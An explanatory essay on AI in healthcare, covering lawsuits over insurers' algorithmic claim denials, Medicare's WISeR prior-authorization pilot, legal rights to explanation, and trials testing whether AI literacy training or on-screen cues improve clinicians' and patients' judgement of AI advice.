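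The plaintiffs now argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a clinician review they did not get. On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence to its answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, whose latest entry is a scheduling order of 18 September, includes no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

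The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) shows that three people who sued in their own names in April 2024 have since died and their estates have replaced them. Their deaths show how little a lawsuit can do for a patient who needs nursing care within the month, though they are not evidence that the denials were wrong.

Other insurers face similar allegations. Members of Cigna plans allege that its doctors used an automated system to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the doctors made each decision in name only. On 30 October, the plan members asked a California court to certify a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

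### Whether 90% of the denials were wrong

The best-known figures from the Lokken case are that about 0.2% of patients appeal and that over 90% of appeals succeed. The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which does not follow from either figure.

The 0.2% figure probably far understates how often these patients appeal. The plaintiffs took it from a KFF study of 2021 claims under Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests in 2023, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. These figures come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

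The plaintiffs state the 90% figure "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but lack direct proof. UnitedHealth Group replied in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) that the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The figure may still be about right for some of naviHealth's decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found insurers overturned 97% of the appealed denials for nursing stays that naviHealth processed.

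Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures were correct, they would show very little about the other denials. Of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. That would prove 18 wrong denials, provided that each reversal followed a proper review. The other 9,980 might all have been right, or all wrong. The table compares this with the 2023 figures, again assuming that every appeal was decided correctly:

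| For every 10,000 denials | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversed | 18 | 960 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have the strongest cases, which would make denials in general look worse than they are. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and some of them will have strong cases too. Independent doctors could estimate the true rate of wrongful denials by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

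The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth gave up late-stage appeals to stay out of court. If so, some of the reversals behind the 90% figure reflect legal tactics rather than a judgement that the patient needed care. The figure also can't be used as an error rate for nH Predict, because it covers only denials and nH Predict also makes predictions for patients whose care UnitedHealth approves.

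Most of the appeals that the plaintiffs describe in detail failed, despite the 90% success rate. Patients who won quickly had less reason to join a lawsuit, and the success rate may also be lower when an insurer cuts a stay short, as it did with Lokken, than when it refuses to authorise one.

### AI review in traditional Medicare

Patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely needed approval before treatment in the past. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year test of prior approval for some services, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to help review the requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose services that it considers vulnerable to fraud or of little benefit to patients. It estimates that waste accounts for 25% of US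 health spending.

The doctor or supplier sends in the request, so a patient may not know that a company's software is reviewing it. Even a well-informed patient could not find out how the software reviews requests. CMS and Humata, one of the companies, declined to disclose the logic of Humata's algorithm or the company's financial incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Each company runs its own algorithm, so patients with the same condition could get different answers in different states.

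CMS says that licensed clinicians make the final decision on every denial and that patients can appeal denied claims. But a refused request is not yet a denied claim, so the patient cannot appeal it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and billed for it. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before any appeal. The provider can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, but that is not an independent review.

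Hospitals have given Congress early data showing longer waits for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. The digital rights group EFF sued for government records and released about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses a service, and EFF opposes the lack of transparency, so both have reasons to stress the failures. The complaints also don't show what share of the refusals were wrong.

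The number of patients affected is probably still small. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* projects a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the selected services. Most of the spending on these services is for skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. That spending has grown mainly because prices rose, and requiring approval does not directly lower prices.

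### Rights to notice, explanation and human review

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

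These rights are weaker in medicine because a clinician usually makes the final decision. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (2026), Ankolekar points out that having a human in charge is meant to protect patients but may also take away their right to an explanation. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, reduces the problem somewhat. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Although the case was about loans, the same reasoning might apply to an insurer's physician who nearly always follows a predicted discharge date.

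Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main reasons for that decision. People have this right if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or rights. Ankolekar describes this as a duty on those who use high-risk AI systems, and notes that much medical software will be high-risk. But Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare and software for emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it. The article would probably cover a public insurer's version of nH Predict, but not software that reads lung scans.

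In the US, patients' rights depend on their state and type of insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Insurers also cannot use an AI tool that relies solely on data about groups of people. These rules come close to what the Lokken plaintiffs want. However, the act does not require denial letters to disclose that AI was used.

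Another California law, AB 3030, requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human. This is not required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes sense if the review is careful, but in Biro and colleagues' simulation of AI-drafted replies, most doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. The law would not have required anyone to tell their patients about the AI.

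*The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post by the technology vendor Artificer Health, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone cannot deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. All three are in the WISeR test, but state insurance laws generally do not bind the federal government's own programme. These laws may not help Medicare Advantage patients either. Tunheim dismissed the Lokken plaintiffs' California claims because federal law already covered how their insurer made decisions, though he did not consider SB 1120. A patient in Los Angeles could therefore be protected by SB 1120 at 64 and lose that protection on joining Medicare at 65.

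### Explanations that patients cannot use

Even a patient who gets an explanation may not be able to use it. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lump in the lung an 87% chance of being cancer and highlights part of the scan. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The radiologist can repeat the number and point to the highlighted area, but neither answers the question.

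Ankolekar argues that an explanation like this could satisfy the law and still be useless to the patient. More technical detail probably would not help, since it can overwhelm people and lead them to leave the decision to the doctor. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need. Ankolekar would instead tell patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are. Developers could then question patients to test whether they understood.

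The argument is persuasive, but it comes from an essay, not an experiment with patients. EU law may demand more than Ankolekar suggests. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and that a complex formula is not enough. But a court can enforce that standard only after someone complains, and an 80-year-old leaving hospital is unlikely to do so.

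A patient who has lost coverage needs to know the specific reason and what evidence could change the decision, not just how the AI works. UnitedHealthcare told Lokken that more days in the facility were not medically necessary and that "a safe discharge plan has been recommended." His family could understand this explanation and still not know which fact to dispute. It would have been more useful to tell them, for example, that the insurer believed he could walk safely and that a therapist's report could change the decision.

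### What better knowledge could change

Some patients would do better if they knew more about appeals. If the share of Medicare Advantage denials that are appealed doubled from 12% to 24%, and about 40% of the extra appeals succeeded, half the present rate, about 480 more patients would get their care approved for every 10,000 denials. They would need to know that they can appeal, how to do it and when the deadline is, which is knowledge about insurance and doesn't require knowing anything about AI.

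AI literacy might help a little. Someone who knew that nH Predict compares patients with similar people could ask their doctor to explain what makes them different, such as living alone or being unable to put weight on a leg. But they would first have to know that the insurer had used the software. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth rarely shares nH Predict's reports, and that its staff refuse requests for them because the information is proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this too.

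Someone other than the patient can have the knowledge needed to contest a denial. When UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's rehabilitation after heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. But Buckner had already gone home and needed a new referral before a nursing facility would take her. The plaintiffs say her condition got worse during the delay. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, persuaded the company to pay for his rehabilitation after a brain injury, but it issued another denial about ten days after he was admitted.

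Glennette Kell's case is the clearest example of a patient who understood the system but could do little to change its decisions. She was in a nursing facility with her leg pinned in a metal frame when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She appealed to an independent reviewer and won, but the company had sent a second denial the day before the decision. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. Each time, she asked which doctor had decided that she no longer needed care, and the company would not tell her. After another operation in November 2023, her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. By then she understood the system well enough to expect more denials, and she went home without the care.

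## Whether training closes the gap

The usual remedy for people who misuse AI is to teach them about it. In healthcare, the argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. People make worse decisions with AI than they could.
2. A main cause is that they do not understand it well enough.
3. Teachers can supply the missing understanding.
4. People who have that understanding will act on it under normal working conditions.

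The first premise has good support. In the Oxford trial, for instance, people using chatbots were far worse at naming possible conditions than the chatbots were alone. The second is more doubtful, because poor design and faulty models cause many of the same errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) also reviewed 11 studies of clinicians' attitudes, and in 10 of them those attitudes influenced how readily clinicians accepted AI recommendations. Such attitudes can come from knowledge of AI, but they can also come from a brief bad experience with hospital software.

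Even if both premises are true, training will disappoint unless the third and fourth are true as well.

### Two studies in which everyone took the course

A trial from Lahore measured how much access to an LLM helps physicians who have been trained to use one, but not how much the training itself helps. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team gave physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using LLMs, then up to six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. Of the 58 who finished, those with access to GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The gap was 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, concludes that the result underscores the "critical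 need for AI education".

The trial does not show what training added, because all of the physicians had taken the course. The researchers randomly assigned only access to ChatGPT, according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). The 27.5-point gain is therefore what GPT-4o added for trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have gained more or less from it. To measure the effect of training, the trial also needed a group that had GPT-4o but had not taken the course.

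The US physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, who gained only two points from GPT-4 without such training, are a poor substitute for that group. They scored 74% without AI, compared with 42.6% for the Lahore physicians, who therefore had far more room to improve with or without the training. The trials also used different models. And the Lahore physicians without GPT-4o may have made less effort, because they had just spent 20 hours training on a tool they then could not use.

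GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so 20 hours of training did not teach them to use it to its full potential. According to LUMS, the researchers' university, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% may be luck, since both performed unevenly and each would sometimes do better by chance. A physician who could tell which cases those were would have outscored both the AI and the average colleague, but the trial does not show whether the course improved this skill, known as calibration.

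A larger study has a similar flaw. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 1.5-hour online course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the pass rate rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test. The questions were multiple choice, and the researchers had picked GPT-4 partly because GPT models do well on medical exam questions. A physician who learned nothing from the course but copied GPT-4's answers might have improved just as much.

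Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. They still argue that AI alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because it helped the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial so little. But those physicians wrote out their reasoning on difficult cases for experts to grade, which is a different task from choosing an option on a list.

They also say that a comparison group was impractical, because few physicians would take two long tests without getting the course in return. But half the physicians could have taken the AI-assisted test just before the course and half just after it. Everyone would still have received the course, and comparing the two halves' scores would have shown what it added.

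Only about a fifth of the eligible physicians finished the study, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. The course told them to examine AI's answers carefully, but afterward nearly three times as many as before believed that AI was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment. Their greater trust may have been justified if they had underrated GPT-4 before. The study did not measure how they treated right and wrong answers, so its results don't show whether it was.

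### Trials that randomised the teaching

*The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* (Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small randomized trial of training at the University of Copenhagen. Eighteen dental students predicted whether removing deep decay would expose a tooth's pulp, the soft tissue that contains the nerve. All of them saw an AI's prediction for each of 292 teeth. Nine had been randomly assigned to first spend an hour learning how the AI worked, how accurate it was and where it fell short, and practising on X-rays.

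The trained students agreed with the AI more often but were hardly more accurate. The study does not give separate figures for the AI's right and wrong predictions, but it is possible to work them out roughly. Each answer was yes or no, so a student who disagreed with the AI was right whenever the AI was wrong. The AI's reported accuracy was 78%, which gives the two middle rows of this table:

| | Trained | Untrained |
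|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 83% | 76% |
| Agreed when it was right (calculated) | about 83% | about 78% |
| Agreed when it was wrong (calculated) | about 82% | about 68% |
| Correct overall | 69% | 68% |

On these figures, the trained students followed the AI's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. They would have done about as well by accepting 83% of its predictions at random. The untrained students were a little more sceptical when the AI was wrong. With only nine students in each group, these results could be due to chance, and Ramezanzade and colleagues calculate that a proper trial needs at least 31 in each.

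They also chose agreement with the AI as their main measure of success. This makes sense if the only problem is under-reliance, which they had seen in an earlier study, but a course that taught students to accept every AI mistake would also score very well. A larger trial with the same main measure could report a clear benefit even if the training did not improve anyone's dentistry.

The best trial of teaching for patients comes from the University of Sydney. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, recruited Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. They randomly assigned people to watch a short animation, look at a set of images with the same messages, or see neither, and analysed answers from 592 of them. Members of the public had helped to write the materials. Participants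 then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try):

| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Whether to see a doctor about symptoms (one of the higher-risk questions) | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |

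This is good evidence for the third premise, at least in the short term. People learned from the training and became warier only of the questions they had been taught to see as risky. They were still as willing as anyone else to ask what a blood test measures. A general warning would probably have made them less willing to ask either kind of question.

Ayre and colleagues measured intentions straight after the lesson, so we don't know whether participants would behave differently at home. Avoiding the risky questions may not always be better, since someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT about chest pain may call a doctor or may do nothing. The key messages also reflect what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, so advice about which questions it handles badly will go out of date as chatbots improve. The animation taught people which questions to ask, which is easier than teaching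 them to recognise a bad answer.

### Whether people who know more judge AI better

The physicians in the study by Qunaibi and colleagues trusted AI more after training, while the Australians trusted it less. Teaching can evidently raise or lower trust, depending on what the teacher stresses and what people see the AI do. Neither change shows whether participants became better at judging when to trust it.

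Several studies measure confidence instead. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards that described the risks of LLMs, with examples. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on it (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance). Some participants also saw cards explaining how LLMs produce their answers, the main topic of many AI courses. These made no clear difference to either measure.

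Worryingly, among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood LLMs less trusted them more and felt more confident about when to use them. The cards narrowed the difference in trust. They were also associated with higher confidence among people who already knew more about AI. This could mean that prior knowledge helped them use the warnings, or only that they felt well informed. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with only two questions, and this result was one of 15 exploratory tests, so it needs repeating.

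*Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 2026 experiment, has a similar weakness. People who played the part of a model in training rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. Self-ratings are a poor test of a literacy course because a persuasive but useless course could also raise them.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, reports that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people with less understanding of LLMs trusted them more. The two papers may be measuring different things, because someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how it fails. If so, more practice with AI will not by itself produce better judgement.

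Better evidence comes from experiments that measure behaviour. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented disease from the colours of cells, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In one experiment, 175 students were told either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Those told about the 20% followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. The two figures give the same information, so these students did better than those told 80% because the fact was put in a more useful form, not because they knew more about the AI.

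In a later experiment, people who were given a general warning about AI errors were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But people who had the AI's help still made more mistakes than people who did the task alone. The task was easy enough that anyone could check the AI's answer at a glance, which is rarely true of a real diagnosis. A warning will probably help less when people can't see the mistake even if they look for it.

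Outside medicine, the results are mixed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. A short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade, and may present facts selectively, roughly halved the chatbot's effect. But a medical chatbot is often right, so halving its influence whether its advice was right or wrong could do harm.

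*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how school pupils managed their use of an LLM in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint which, according to its title, found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Some people can evidently learn to be more careful with AI, but there is much less evidence that they learn when to be careful.

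### Acting on it at work

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Physicians in the Lahore access trial spent about ten minutes on each case, without waiting patients or phone calls. Even in conditions like these, training did not reliably protect physicians from flawed advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the Lahore trial with planted errors, physicians with as much training as those in the access trial scored 14 points lower when half the cases included flawed advice.

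*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) surveyed nurses at a single Romanian hospital. Those who knew more about the rules for using AI were much more likely to use the early-warning system as hospital procedures required. This is encouraging, but conscientious nurses may both learn the rules and follow them, and using the system correctly could itself teach the rules.

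Nurses with previous training also followed procedure more often, but this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much the nurses knew. If training works by giving nurses knowledge, comparing nurses with equal knowledge would hide its effect. However, the link was also not significant in a separate weighted analysis, so the study is only weak evidence that training helps.

Some proposals try to build habits as well as knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, an article on treating severe infections, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the AI's advice, check deliberately for contradictions, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. It also recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, much as pilots practise engine failures. This seems more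 promising than a lecture on neural networks because clinicians would rehearse what they are supposed to do. But the extra steps take time, which a clinic that bought AI to see more patients may not allow.

### Accuracy cues on the screen

Software could remind busy doctors to be careful when it matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other showed a score and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different LLMs. The physicians who saw the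 cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were each to rate their confidence in the recommendation. One of the three raters was therefore to be the model that gave the advice. The software would average the ratings and compare the result with ChatGPT's usual accuracy. If that accuracy is 85%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% give a red light because their average, 70%, is lower. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% give an orange light. The light turns green only if all three ratings are 100%.

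The cues work only if the models disagree about bad advice. If all three were trained on the same outdated guideline, for instance, each might give the wrong recommendation a score of 95%, and the light would be orange, as it would be for most good advice. A doctor who had learned to rely on the colours could then do worse than one who had never seen them.

The errors the researchers planted may also be easier for the models to detect than real ones, because GPT-5.1 might never have made them itself. A model may well give its own mistake a high rating, since it has already treated the wrong answer as plausible. The 7.6-point gain could therefore overstate how much the cues would help with errors in ordinary use. On the other hand, if the cues helped only with the three flawed vignettes, the gain on those was about 15 points.

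Both groups had been trained and only the screen differed, so the gain came from the design. The physicians with cues did not need to know more about how LLMs fail, because the software flagged which recommendations to doubt. Showing the general accuracy figure was arguably a small form of teaching, and the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the coloured light. But the figure stayed on the screen, so physicians did not have to remember it.

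### Public education, redesign and testing with users

People who favour public education see preventing patients' mistakes as a secondary aim. In a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, two patients describe using AI to challenge the health system. One was taking a medicine that made her restless legs syndrome worse. She found newer guidelines through a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o condense them into a page for her doctor, who read it and agreed to change the treatment. The other used four AI tools to contest a hospital contract that would have forced him to switch brands of implanted defibrillator.

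These writers consider knowing how to write a good prompt the bare minimum. They argue that most AI in healthcare serves institutions' priorities, so they want patients to ask whose interests a system serves and to treat a chatbot as a partner in thinking. They accept that many patients lack the money, skills or internet access to do this, and that individual effort cannot fix an unfair system. Their two examples also depended on unusual determination and considerable health literacy. Teaching can improve health literacy. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a randomised trial in which a short podcast made 250 US parents more critical of health claims and more inclined towards evidence-based treatments. The podcast was about health claims in general, so some of the most useful teaching for chatbot users may not need to mention AI.

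Supporters of redesign point to the conditions in which people make decisions. The nudge trial's registration lists crowded clinics, tired doctors and payment systems that reward speed, and a course can't change any of these. A better-designed screen reaches everyone who uses the product, including people who would never sign up for a course.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that the way a chatbot presents itself can greatly affect whether community health workers follow its wrong advice. Workers followed 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that posed as a friend, but only 9.1% from one that spoke for the health department. They still trusted 90.5% of the health department chatbot's correct advice. Surprisingly, the more authoritative chatbot made people more discerning, though the percentages may be based on few answers (9.1% is one in eleven). If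 the result holds up, changing the chatbot's name and tone made workers more discerning, which hours of training have not been shown to do. It would also mean that a company could make over-reliance much worse by making its chatbot friendlier.

Others think companies should have to test how real people use a product before releasing it. Bean and colleagues drew this conclusion from the Oxford trial, in which neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how people would do. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after LLM feedback, and were very satisfied with its recommendations. A company that measured only usage and satisfaction would have considered this a success. But on average, the workers' diagnoses did not move significantly closer to those of physicians who examined the same patients,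 and the workers were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when those physicians agreed with it.

Testing finds problems but doesn't fix them, so it works best alongside one of the other remedies. It is also slow, and a company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Testing should therefore be quick and repeated, but the delay is a weak reason to skip it for a product that millions of people will ask about chest pain.

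### A trial that would settle it

To find out whether training improves judgement, researchers would have to vary both the training and the quality of the AI's advice in the same trial. They would randomly assign clinicians to take an AI course either before or after diagnosing a set of cases. Both groups would diagnose the same cases, some with correct advice and some with incorrect advice, and the researchers would record how often each group followed each kind.

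The total score is not enough. Here are some invented results for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Score if half the advice is wrong | Score if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Trained, and warier of everything | 55% | 35% | 60% | 56% |
| Trained, and more trusting of everything | 95% | 75% | 60% | 88% |
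| Trained, and better calibrated | 85% | 35% | 75% | 83% |

If half the AI's advice is wrong, as in the Lahore error trial, a course that makes people warier and one that makes them more trusting both appear to have no effect. With a more accurate AI, the first course does real harm and the second looks like the best of all, even though people who take it accept three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are. Only separate rates for following correct and incorrect advice show what a course taught.

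The untrained group should spend the same number of hours on an ordinary course in diagnosis, so that extra medical practice cannot explain any difference between the groups. Everyone should do some cases without AI, to show which mistakes they would have made anyway. The wrong advice should include errors that a current model made by itself. Half of each group could also see accuracy cues like those in the nudge trial, to compare training directly with redesign and show whether people need both.

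A version for patients would let people describe symptoms to a live chatbot in their own words and then choose what care to seek. Some would first take a lesson like the Australian one, and some would use a chatbot that asked better questions. The researchers would need to make some of the chatbot's replies wrong, so the participants should be healthy people working from vignettes.

To test the fourth premise, the researchers would repeat the clinicians' trial some months later, with simulated patients included in an ordinary working day. If the trained group caught more errors in the quiet session but not during a busy clinic, the course would have taught them a skill they had no chance to use there. The hospital would then do better to change the software or the schedule than to pay for more lessons.
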